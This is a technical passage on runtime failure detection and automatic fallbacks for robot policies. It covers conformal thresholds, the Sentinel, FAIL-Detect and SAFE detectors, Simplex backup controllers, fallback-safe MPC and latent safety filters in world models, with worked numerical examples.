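4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate a, and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
5. Take the k-th score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new run exceeds it.

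With 99 runs and a = 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. With 19 runs, k is 19 and the threshold is the highest score. With fewer than 19, k is larger than n, and no finite threshold can guarantee a rate of 5%.

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the n recorded runs and the new run could have come in any order with equal probability. Independent runs from a source that never changes satisfy it. Under this assumption, and leaving ties aside, the new run's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. It exceeds the k-th recorded score exactly when its rank is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so

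P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ a,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − a). Ties can only lower this probability.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, which helps with robots because their scores rarely follow a standard distribution. It does require one score per run, because readings from the same run don't count as separate samples.

The bound is also an average over both the calibration data and the new run, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains. The false-alarm rate for a particular set of calibration runs can therefore exceed the bound. With 19 independent runs and the highest score as the threshold, the true rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 scores fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. The rate can also vary between kinds of run. If a tenth of the robot's normal walks are on gravel, a detector could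 flag half of those, flag no others, and still meet the 5% bound.

A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only false alarms. A detector that ignored the robot and drew a random number for each run would satisfy the guarantee but catch only 5% of failures. Any bound on missed detections would also require recorded failures, and would hold only for failures of the same kind.

Exchangeability also fails when the agent enters a situation unlike those in the calibration runs. An alarm is then some evidence that the new run differs from them, but the difference may be harmless. A new carpet, for example, can push the false-alarm rate far above a. The absence of an alarm doesn't establish that the run is similar, because a dangerous change can leave the score low.

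### Failing calmly

Some policies fail while still acting steadily. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor with separate tests for erratic and steady failures. Sentinel is designed for policies that learn from human demonstrations and choose at random among several reasonable ways of doing a task. Such a policy might plan its next 16 actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again.

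The test for erratic behaviour, STAC, compares successive plans where they overlap. A policy may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but it shouldn't keep changing its mind. Since each plan is a random sample, STAC draws a batch of plans at each decision and measures the statistical distance D between successive batches. Its score is the running total

ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ.

Because no distance is negative, the total never falls, so it exceeds the threshold at some point in a run if and only if its final value does. Agia and colleagues could therefore apply split conformal prediction to the final totals and obtain a bound that covers the whole run.

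In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box whose size lay outside the range in the demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 41% of these runs. STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. Three detectors that measured how much the observations differed from familiar ones caught every failure, but they also flagged every success. The box was out-of-distribution in all the runs, so its unfamiliarity could not distinguish successes from failures. Two other scores, based on how well the policy's network removed noise added to its own actions, did about as well as STAC here. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block, only STAC exceeded 90% accuracy when failures and successes had equal weight.

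STAC did much worse on a task in which robots had to cover an object, detecting 12% of the failures. When the object lay in an unfamiliar place, the policy often put the cover down in the wrong spot, but its successive plans still agreed with one another. Sentinel therefore also gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model classifies the run as going well or failing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) caught 85% of the failures this way. Together the two tests caught 88%, with false alarms in 11% of successful runs.

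The progress check depended heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4o was the most reliable of three models at judging the box task, but it flagged 95% of the successful runs in the covering task. It also took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which may be acceptable when a robot is putting something in the wrong place, but not when it is about to knock something over. Newer models may well do better, but the conformal proof doesn't cover their judgements. Because Sentinel stops the robot if either test fires, the two false-alarm rates can add up.

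On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. But Agia and colleagues had set STAC's threshold at the 95th percentile of only ten runs. With ten runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that split conformal prediction can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

### A threshold that varies during the task

Normal scores often rise and fall in the course of a task, for example when a gripper first touches an object. A constant threshold has to sit above the highest normal peak, so it can miss a moderately high score during a quiet phase. FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, lets the threshold change with time. It learns from successful runs alone:

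1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μₜ at each step t and a width sₜ, based on how far ordinary runs stray from the mean.
3. For each run j in the second group, find its largest scaled excursion above the mean, Eⱼ = maxₜ (scoreⱼₜ − μₜ) / sₜ.
4. Let h be the value that a share 1 − a of these excursions stay below, and raise an alarm when a new score exceeds μₜ + h·sₜ.

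Each run in the second group contributes one number, so the rank argument also applies to whole runs, with the same small correction for n.

Xu and colleagues compared nine signals on six tasks. Six signals came from trained networks, including random network distillation and density estimates. The other three, including STAC, used direct calculations. In simulation, robots put a square nut on a peg, moved a can, assembled a frame for hanging a tool, and passed a hammer between two arms. A real two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised the simulated camera by 10 cm partway through the run. For the real robot, they crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or supplied a green cloth when training had included only white and gray ones.

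Accuracy was the average of two shares, the failures detected and the successful runs that raised no alarm, so a coin toss would score 50%. The best signal in each setting averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages somewhat overstate what an engineer could expect, because the engineer would have to choose a signal before knowing which would perform best. The signal logpZO, which passes an observation through a normalizing flow and takes the squared length of the result, was the most consistent. It came first in 10 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and was among the three fastest signals in seven of eight settings. On average, its alarms came before a successful run would have ended.

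The varying threshold itself had mixed effects. When Xu and colleagues used it in STAC instead of a constant threshold, alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings. In the nut task, which takes about 151 steps, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. But accuracy, weighted to count the rarer outcome more, improved in only five settings, and it fell from 0.72 to 0.46 when the camera moved during the hammer task.

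No single value of a suited every task. With random network distillation, raising a from 1% to 20% increased the same weighted accuracy from 0.62 to 0.76 on the nut task, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.79 on the hammer task with the moved camera. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing a according to how serious a false alarm would be.

Thresholds calibrated on familiar runs worked reasonably well when the simulated camera moved. On the real robot, they often failed under unfamiliar conditions, and with some signals every run set off the alarm. Xu and colleagues point out that even the successful runs under these conditions were often slow or jerky, so some of those alarms may have been justified. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions generally improved accuracy. But this requires knowing about the change and waiting for the robot to succeed a few times under it, so it cannot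 help with genuinely novel conditions.

### Detectors for vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action policy is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its owners expect to give it tasks it has never seen, so an unfamiliar input is a poor reason to stop it. *SAFE* (2025) proposes reading the policy's internal activations instead. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns these activations into a failure score. *SAFE* uses successful runs of the development tasks to set a time-varying conformal threshold for that score.

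In simulation, one version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, AUROC dropped from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones. The false alarm rate on unseen tasks also exceeded the conformal bound in three of five benchmarks, which *SAFE* attributes to a possible difference between the distributions of calibration and test scores.

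*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE under larger changes, including clutter, new lighting and reworded instructions. Its own version of SAFE adds runs with deliberately altered scenes and instructions to both the training and the calibration data. The table gives F1 scores for the policies OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, averaged over nine values of a from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught.

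| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always raise an alarm | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every column. But with π0 on the real robot, both had much lower F1 scores than a detector that flags every run. The detectors are better than this comparison suggests, because F1 doesn't count successful runs that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, and the averages include strict thresholds that may catch few failures. Still, neither can be relied on to catch most of that policy's failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their altered runs cover only some of the possible changes, and that adding these runs doesn't restore exchangeability.

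Other detectors from 2026 change what the alarm refers to. *FailureSpot* (2026) aims to find the moment when a failure begins, though its threshold is again set using successful runs on familiar tasks. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. This could give earlier warnings, but the detector is trained on recorded failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores and raises an alarm if either exceeds its own conformal threshold. If each threshold allows 5% false alarms, the pair may allow up to 10%, so an engineer who wants 5% overall could set each at 2.5%.

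### Adjusting the threshold while the agent acts

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability. It moves the threshold after each outcome. Suppose the robot predicts how far its foot will slide, and at each step it also computes a bound that the prediction error should stay below. The target a is the share of steps at which the error may exceed the bound. The method keeps a working value aₜ, sets the bound so that a share 1 − aₜ of past errors lie below it, and then updates

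aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g(a − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if not, and g is a step size. When the error exceeds the bound, aₜ decreases and the next bound widens. Otherwise, the next bound narrows slightly. If aₜ drops below zero, the bound becomes infinite.

Let a = 0.1 and g = 0.05, so that aₜ falls by 0.045 after an error exceeds the bound and rises by 0.005 otherwise. For simplicity, suppose that past errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 cm and that the record of them stays fixed, so the bound is 2(1 − aₜ) cm. The robot reaches wet leaves at step 3, and from then on every error is 1.92 cm.

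| Step | aₜ | Bound (cm) | Error (cm) | Exceeds bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.80 | 0.60 | no |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1.79 | 1.10 | no |
| 3 | 0.110 | 1.78 | 1.92 | yes |
| 4 | 0.065 | 1.87 | 1.92 | yes |
| 5 | 0.020 | 1.96 | 1.92 | no |
| 6 | 0.025 | 1.95 | 1.92 | no |
| 7 | 0.030 | 1.94 | 1.92 | no |

Every error on the leaves is at least 1.92 cm, compared with only 4% of errors on dry ground. But by step 5 the bound has widened enough to cover these larger errors. It then narrows until the error exceeds it at step 10, widens again, and repeats this cycle every ten steps. If the robot raised an alarm whenever the error exceeded the bound, it would raise two on reaching the leaves and then one every ten steps, the same rate as on dry ground.

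The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps they sum to

aₜ₌ₜ₊₁ − a₁ = g(T·a − number of excesses), with the left side taken after the last step.

The left side is the total change in the working value. That value always stays between −g and 1 + g, the range given in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), so if it starts between 0 and 1 it can't change by more than 1 + g. Dividing by gT gives

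|share of steps with an excess − a| ≤ (1 + g) / (gT).

With g = 0.05, the right side is 21/T, so after 1,000 steps the share is within 2.1 percentage points of the target. The derivation makes no assumption about the data, so the result holds for arbitrary sequences, as *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes. This includes the sequence a robot produces on ice.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it is weaker than it may appear. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule that achieves approximately the target average while ignoring the data. The rule uses the widest possible bound for a share 1 − a of the steps and a bound of zero for the rest. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) likewise points out that achieving the target average does not ensure that the bounds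 are informative or that they are reliable at any particular time. For a monitor that runs 20 times a second, a target of 1% allows 720 excesses an hour. The average would be the same if they all fell within the 36 seconds when the robot was crossing a dangerous slope.

Adaptive conformal inference widens the bound after each error that exceeds it, which normally prevents such a long streak but can't prevent the failures that trigger the widening. If the errors on the leaves were 5 cm, larger than any in the record, the bound would fail at steps 3, 4 and 5 and then become infinite. No error can exceed an infinite bound, so the steps on which the robot uses it bring the average failure rate back towards its target, even though the bound gives the robot no information about where its foot will land.

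Stronger guarantees require stronger assumptions. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* also bounds the expected error rate at a single step, but only for an environment that switches between hidden states in a statistically stable way. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) describes variants whose step size shrinks over time. These keep the long-run guarantee and also approach the correct error rate when all the data come from one distribution, but smaller steps slow the response when the distribution changes.

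The widening bound can still be useful, for instance to set the margins of a safety filter. A detector can also raise an alarm when the bound becomes too wide, say above 1.9 cm in the example, which would happen at step 5, after two excesses. But this alarm again relies on a fixed threshold, and the long-run guarantee doesn't limit how often the bound crosses that threshold on dry ground or ensure that it does so in time on ice.

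## Automatic fallbacks: stopping, backup controllers and safety filters

An alarm is useful only if it sounds while the agent can still reach a safe state. The agent's fallback is what it does automatically after the alarm, such as stopping, switching to a simpler controller, or replacing a risky action with a safer one. The fallback must not depend on the knowledge that has just failed. For example, if a robot's vision network can't interpret the scene, the robot shouldn't use that network to choose where to stop.

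### Time and distance

Suppose a car travels at speed v, its brakes take effect τ seconds after a danger begins, and it then decelerates at b. Before it stops, it covers a distance of

vτ + v² / (2b).

The table uses a delay of 0.5 s, with b = 6 m/s² for a dry road and 1 m/s² for ice.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Total on a dry road | Total on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 10 m | 39 m |
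| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 23 m | 103 m |
| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 78 m | 400 m |

At 50 km/h, halving the delay shortens the stopping distance by 3.5 m, while ice lengthens it by 80 m. A fallback timed for a dry road would therefore start far too late on ice, even with a perfect detector. Engineers can reduce this risk by timing the fallback for the weakest plausible braking, but the car must then always drive more slowly or keep a longer distance.

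Some detectors raise an alarm before the failure happens. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, report a lead time of 410 ms for a monitor on a robot arm that picks up sweets. If an agent would reach the danger L seconds after the alarm and needs r seconds to react, it can stop in time only if

v ≤ 2b(L − r).

With L = 0.41 s, r = 0.1 s and b = 6 m/s², the limit is 3.7 m/s, or about 13 km/h. A warning that gives a slow arm plenty of time would come too late for a car in city traffic.

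### Where stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the most common fallback, but it is safe only when the agent can safely stay still. A four-legged robot can freeze with all its feet on level ground, but it would fall if it froze mid-stride. A drone that cuts its motors in the air drops, and a car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps driving.

Moving to a safer place has its own risks, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits, the taxi moved about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 miles per hour (11 km/h) before it stopped again.

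In a recall report filed the next month, Cruise told the federal road-safety regulator that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over clears the road for other traffic. Here the taxi had already stopped, which was safer, but the perception error led its fallback to move it again. The recall changed the software to keep the cars stopped after crashes of this kind. Staying stopped would also have given a remote operator time to look at the scene.

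### A simple controller in reserve

If stopping isn't enough, an agent can switch to a controller that is less capable but better understood. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has three parts: a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple controller with verifiable behaviour, and a decision module that chooses between them. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

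Engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its limits. At each step, the decision module checks whether the machine would still be in this region after one more action by the complex controller. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a wheeled robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. If the decision module runs every 0.1 s and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the robot could travel 0.21 m and reach 2.2 m/s before the next decision. It would then need another 1.21 m to stop. The module therefore has to switch at 1.42 m rather than 1 m from the wall.

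The decision module checks where the machine is heading, so it catches a bad command without a novelty detector, whether the cause is an unfamiliar image, a programming error or a flaw in the simulator. But the recovery region depends on a model of the machine and on accurate measurements of its state. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 1 m/s², and the switch at 1.42 m would come too late. The approach also requires a simple controller that can keep the machine safe. Braking a cart is easy to verify, but keeping a four-legged robot upright on loose rubble may require the same policy that engineers are worried about.

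### Planning for the loss of perception

Many backup controllers need to know where the robot is, and a robot may get that information from the same neural network that fails. In 2023, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, proposed a way to prepare for this. They assume that a few basic measurements y, such as a drone's orientation and velocity, stay accurate when the vision network fails. They then look for a recovery region R, in which the robot can stay safe using those measurements alone. In symbols, there must be a recovery policy π for which

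f(x, π(y), w) is in R for every state x in R and every possible disturbance w,

where f gives the next state and w might be a gust of wind. For a delivery drone, R could be the set of states in which it has landed in a field. A landed drone doesn't need to see obstacles to avoid hitting them.

The drone also has to be able to reach the field. Sinha and colleagues use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Their version works as follows:

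1. Estimate the state with the vision network, and assume that the error stays within a chosen limit.
2. Plan two sequences of actions. One pursues the task. The other is a fallback that uses only the basic measurements and ends in the recovery region, whatever the wind and the estimation errors do within their limits.
3. Require both plans to begin with the same action, and carry it out.
4. If an alarm sounds at the next step, follow the rest of the fallback plan, which the controller computed before the fault. Otherwise, plan again.

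Because the plans share their first action, the robot never takes a step that rules out the fallback. The team proves that the robot stays within its safety limits as long as a feasible plan exists at the start and the monitor doesn't miss a fault.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It flew slowly, keeping the option of landing on the near side until it found a way to reach the field on the far side. A drone with a conventional planner, which looked for a fallback only after the vision failed, had to crash-land on the road. These simulations assumed perfect fault detection, so they tested only the planning.

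A second simulation tested both. An aircraft taxied down a runway, using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings to estimate its position. Rain, snow or darkness could then set in during a run. The fallback was to brake, and the alarm came from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, but they calibrated it on perception faults instead of normal runs, so it bounds missed detections. With n recorded faults and a chosen tolerance δ, the chance of missing a fault is at most

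δ + 1 / (n + 1),

provided new faults resemble the recorded ones. With 49 recorded faults and δ = 3%, the bound is 5%. Any useful monitor with a 5% bound needs about 20 recorded faults.

The team calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. However, the calibration runs included the same kinds of bad weather as the test runs. Any difference between the calibration and test runs weakens the guarantee, by an amount that nobody can compute for a kind of fault that hasn't occurred yet. The planning method is more robust to surprises than the alarm, because it allows the vision network to be wrong by any amount. But it still needs the basic measurements to be right and the disturbances to stay within their limits, and it has no way of returning to normal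 operation after an alarm.

### Blending two controllers

An abrupt switch between controllers can make a robot jerk back and forth when the signal hovers around the threshold. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, avoided the switch by combining a policy trained in simulation with a hand-designed controller. Each proposes an action with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the robot draws its action from a combined distribution with mean

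μ = (μ₁σ₂² + μ₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where 1 stands for the policy and 2 for the controller. The policy's variance comes from an ensemble of policies. The controller's comes from feeding it slightly altered sensor readings, with a minimum that the engineer sets.

Suppose the policy proposes driving at 0.25 m/s and the controller proposes 0.10 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s. If the policy's standard deviation is 0.05 m/s, the policy gets 80% of the weight and the combined mean is 0.22 m/s. If the policy's standard deviation rises to 0.30 m/s in an unfamiliar corridor, the policy gets 10% of the weight and the combined mean drops to 0.115 m/s.

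The team tried this on a wheeled robot in a cluttered office. The policy alone collided with something on both test routes. The controller alone finished in 274 and 277 seconds, and the combination in 135 and 117. On a robot arm, the controller and the combination each reached 98.2% of goals, compared with 78.6% for the policy alone. The paper mentions ten goals, which must have been attempted repeatedly to give these percentages, so the number of trials is unclear.

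Unlike switching, averaging can combine two safe actions into an unsafe one. If the policy steers left around a pillar and the controller steers right with equal confidence, their average drives into the pillar. The method also relies on the policies disagreeing when they are wrong. In Ahmed and Begum's sweet-picking task, disagreement among five policies identified unsafe states with an AUROC of 0.525, close to chance, because the policies tended to choose the same wrong action. The hand-designed controller would then get little weight when the robot needed it. Disagreement can also be high when nothing is wrong. Rana and colleagues saw it rise at the start of familiar arm movements, because there were several good ways to begin.

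### Safety filters inside a world model

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it only if it could lead to a failure. Older filters needed equations for both the machine's dynamics and the failure, but some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to write as equations (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, *AnySafe*, 2025). A latent safety filter instead learns the dynamics and the failure from recordings. It works with a world model's latent state z and has three main parts.

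The failure set contains the states that count as failures. A classifier trained on labelled recordings gives each state a margin l(z), which is negative inside the failure set.

The value function measures how close the best possible behaviour comes to failure:

V(z) = max over policies of min over future times t of l(zₜ).

Suppose the walking robot approaches the edge of a platform at 1 m/s, and l is its distance from the edge in metres. The best it can do is brake, which takes 0.5 m. At 0.8 m from the edge, V = 0.3. At 0.3 m, V = −0.2, although l is still 0.3. The robot hasn't failed yet, but it can no longer avoid failing, and the classifier alone wouldn't detect that.

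The value function satisfies the recursion

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

where z′ is the next state that the world model predicts. Reinforcement learning inside the world model uses a discounted version of this rule to train V, along with a safety policy that picks the action with the highest value.

The robot carries out the proposed action if the predicted state has V above a small threshold δ. Otherwise, the safety policy acts.

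A filter of this kind can detect only the failures that its labels cover. AnySafe lets a user specify another failure at run time by supplying an image of what to avoid, but someone still has to notice the danger first. The filter also depends on the world model's accuracy, because V was trained on the model's predictions and the switching rule applies V to another prediction. If the model predicts a safer outcome than an action would really have, the filter will overestimate that action's safety too.

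### A slippery patch that disagreement missed

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares three existing filters that handle such errors differently. LatentSafe, the basic version, uses a fixed value function and a fixed threshold. UNISafe adds an ensemble of models that predict the next latent state. It treats states where their predictions disagree strongly as failures, so the safety policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations. AcoFi adjusts the threshold while the robot acts. It compares its estimate of an action's value with a second estimate based on the value of the next state, and it becomes more cautious when the first estimate turns out too high.

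Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the model's prediction error at each step, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new observation. It sets a radius q from these errors using adaptive conformal inference, which widens a bound after an error exceeds it. It then searches all latent states within q of the next prediction for the lowest value and applies the switching rule to that value.

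Suppose the predicted state has V = 0.40, the threshold is 0.15, and V falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. Within a radius of 0.5, the lowest V is 0.30, so the proposed action goes ahead. Within a radius of 1.5, the lowest V is 0.10, which is below the threshold, so the safety policy takes over. A cap on the radius, set from calibration runs, keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to any real state. The radius starts at the cap and shrinks if the model's predictions prove accurate, which makes the filter less cautious.

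The first test used a simulated car that moves forward at constant speed and can only steer. The world model learned from 1,500 runs. The researchers then added a slippery patch that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast, which none of those runs had contained. In the run they describe in detail, the car entered the patch at step 10 on its way towards an obstacle:

- UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the collision. A map of the score over many positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the patch.
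- AcoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, so the threshold didn't move, and the car crashed. Both of its value estimates came from the same value function, trained on the same wrong dynamics, so they could agree with each other while both were wrong.
- Prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch. The radius grew, the lowest value fell, and the safety policy steered the car clear.

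The patch is the simulated counterpart of the wet leaves that our walking robot meets. The ensemble failed here because its disagreement never rose. Berger and colleagues found a different failure in *Biased Dreams*, where disagreement started high and then faded during long rollouts.

### Stalling and late action on robot arms

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which failed. They tested the filters first under normal conditions and then with two kinds of mismatch. In one, the world model assumed that the time between steps was twice or half its true value. In the other, it received camera images that were two or four steps old.

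Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. Under mismatch, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and AcoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often left the task unfinished because its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold, which triggered the safety policy and stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's more varied movements and contacts made the ensemble members disagree more often. The same signal was therefore too low in the car test and too high in the arm test, so an engineer who had tuned it on one task could not easily have predicted how it would behave on the other.

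Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more tasks unfinished under mismatch. After the safety policy pulled the arm back, the original policy had to resume from a position it had not encountered in training. It is better for the arm to stall than to break a vase, but stalling would be more serious for a robot that can't safely wait.

In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 recorded command sequences that led to success and 20 that led to failure. They ran each replay with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, but LatentSafe and AcoFi prevented few. When the world model received images ten steps old (about two thirds of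 a second at this robot's rate), disagreement again stayed below its threshold, and the best of the older filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

Replays can't show whether a filter would stall, because the recorded commands continue regardless of what the arm has done. The hardware results therefore don't contradict UNISafe's stalling in simulation. Delayed images also favour a filter based on prediction error, because they directly widen the gap between predictions and observations. A missing variable that leaves the images unchanged until the accident, such as the rot in our robot's boardwalk, would not widen that gap in time to warn the filter.

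Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter reacts to errors after they occur and offers no formal guarantee of safety. They do prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the bound is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, it allows the error to exceed the radius in at most a share of

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

of T steps, with 95% probability. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47%. The proof also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and they may not if the safety policy takes over and the calibration runs contain no such recoveries. The search for the lowest value takes time as well. The filter needed about 40 ms per step on a fast graphics card, compared with about 18 ms for the others. This was quick enough for an arm that makes 15 decisions a second, but too slow for our walking robot, which makes fifty.

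Another problem is that the safety policy learned to act inside the same world model whose errors triggered it. On the slippery patch, it steered away from the obstacle, which still worked at a higher speed. If the patch had reversed the steering, switching to the safety policy early would only have caused the crash sooner. The filter meets the first condition for a fallback better than its predecessors, but it doesn't fully meet the second.

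### Training against bad outcomes

Training the safety policy against pessimistic predictions can make it less dependent on accurate ones. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) does this with a method called LUCID. The motivating example is a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may succeed or flip the egg, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot can't observe.

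During training, a second network acts as an opponent. For each state and action, it shifts the world model's prediction towards the next state with the lowest safety value, and the safety policy learns to handle these worse outcomes. Without limits, the opponent would produce impossible disasters and the robot would learn that nothing is safe. LUCID therefore keeps the KL divergence D(P‖Q) between the shifted prediction P and the model's own prediction Q below a limit, and requires that the resulting states not be out-of-distribution according to a separate novelty score. It sets both limits using conformal prediction on held-out runs.

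Seo and Bajcsy tested this on a simulated car for which they could compute the correct answer. In one version, the car randomly reversed its steering commands. In the other, something pushed it sideways or along its path. An ordinary latent filter failed in 11.4% of runs with reversed steering and 21.8% of runs with pushes. LUCID failed in 3.8% and 2.1%. However, LUCID misclassified more safe states as unsafe than the ordinary filter did, 3.7% compared with 0.6% under reversed steering and 2.3% compared with none under pushes. Taking the worst of ten random predictions missed even fewer unsafe states than LUCID, but under pushes it misclassified 16.2% of the safe ones. On a real robot arm, LUCID reduced the failure rate of a safety filter from 44% to 13%.

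These disturbances also appeared in the training data, so the world model had learned how they make outcomes vary. LUCID therefore prepares a robot for the kinds of disturbance it was trained on. For a slippery patch that no training run contained, the model's predictions would be narrow and wrong, and the limits would keep the opponent close to those predictions. The second constraint also excludes unfamiliar states by design, so LUCID treats them as impossible, while UNISafe treats them as failures. Both choices cause errors. Cao and Bansal's filter responds after an error occurs, so in principle it could cover some of what LUCID leaves out.

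### Correcting an action without a world model

TAIL-Safe monitors a policy trained on human demonstrations to pick up objects, without using a learned dynamics model. It computes three scores: whether the object is in the camera's view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network combines the scores into a margin h, changing their weights as the task progresses because the gripper has to block the camera's view just before it grasps. Another network, Q, learns to predict the lowest margin during the rest of the run.

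Learning Q requires examples of failure, which Ahmed and Begum collected without risk to the robot. They took 100 photographs of the scene and reconstructed it in three dimensions in about 20 minutes. They then ran the policy in this copy about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and altered actions. About 40% of the runs failed.

If Q is negative for a proposed action a, the robot adjusts the action in small steps,

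a ← a + 0.05 · ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖,

until Q is no longer negative or ten steps have passed. The gradient ∇Q points in the direction in which Q rises fastest. To make it useful, training shapes Q like a smooth hill around actions that worked. Without this shaping and a limit on how abruptly Q can change, the surface was nearly flat, and the correction succeeded from only 20% of unsafe starting states. With both, it succeeded from all of them.

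On a real robot arm, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs on two tasks. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each task, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The baseline is approximate because two of the published success rates without TAIL-Safe don't correspond to whole numbers of runs.

The tests moved objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30°, the same range the simulated runs had covered. Ahmed and Begum report that Q becomes unreliable when objects lie further away, and that no safe set exists when the arm is far from its usual positions. Contact in the three-dimensional copy also made grasping slightly too easy, and 8% of the grasps that failed on the real arm succeeded in the copy. TAIL-Safe therefore shows how well a fallback can work inside a range that engineers have mapped in advance. Outside that range, a correction that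 follows the gradient of Q could move the arm in any direction, and stopping is probably safer.

### The cost of refusing safe actions

A filter can avoid every accident by rejecting every action, so its safety record means little unless we also measure how much it restricts the agent. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that part of this restriction comes from the latent state. If an encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to nearly the same latent state, the filter has to accept both or reject both.

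They define safety through a backup, in this case braking. A state is recoverable if braking from there avoids failure for a set number of steps and ends in a state where the robot can stay safely. An action is a hazard if it leads out of the recoverable set. To measure the effect of the encoder, they group similar latent states and actions into cells and compute

overlap = safe actions in cells that also contain a hazard / all safe actions.

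If 400 of 1,000 safe recorded actions share a cell with a recorded hazard, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 400 actions to avoid every recorded hazard. The overlap describes the encoder, and a filter that makes finer distinctions may avoid the same hazards while refusing fewer safe actions.

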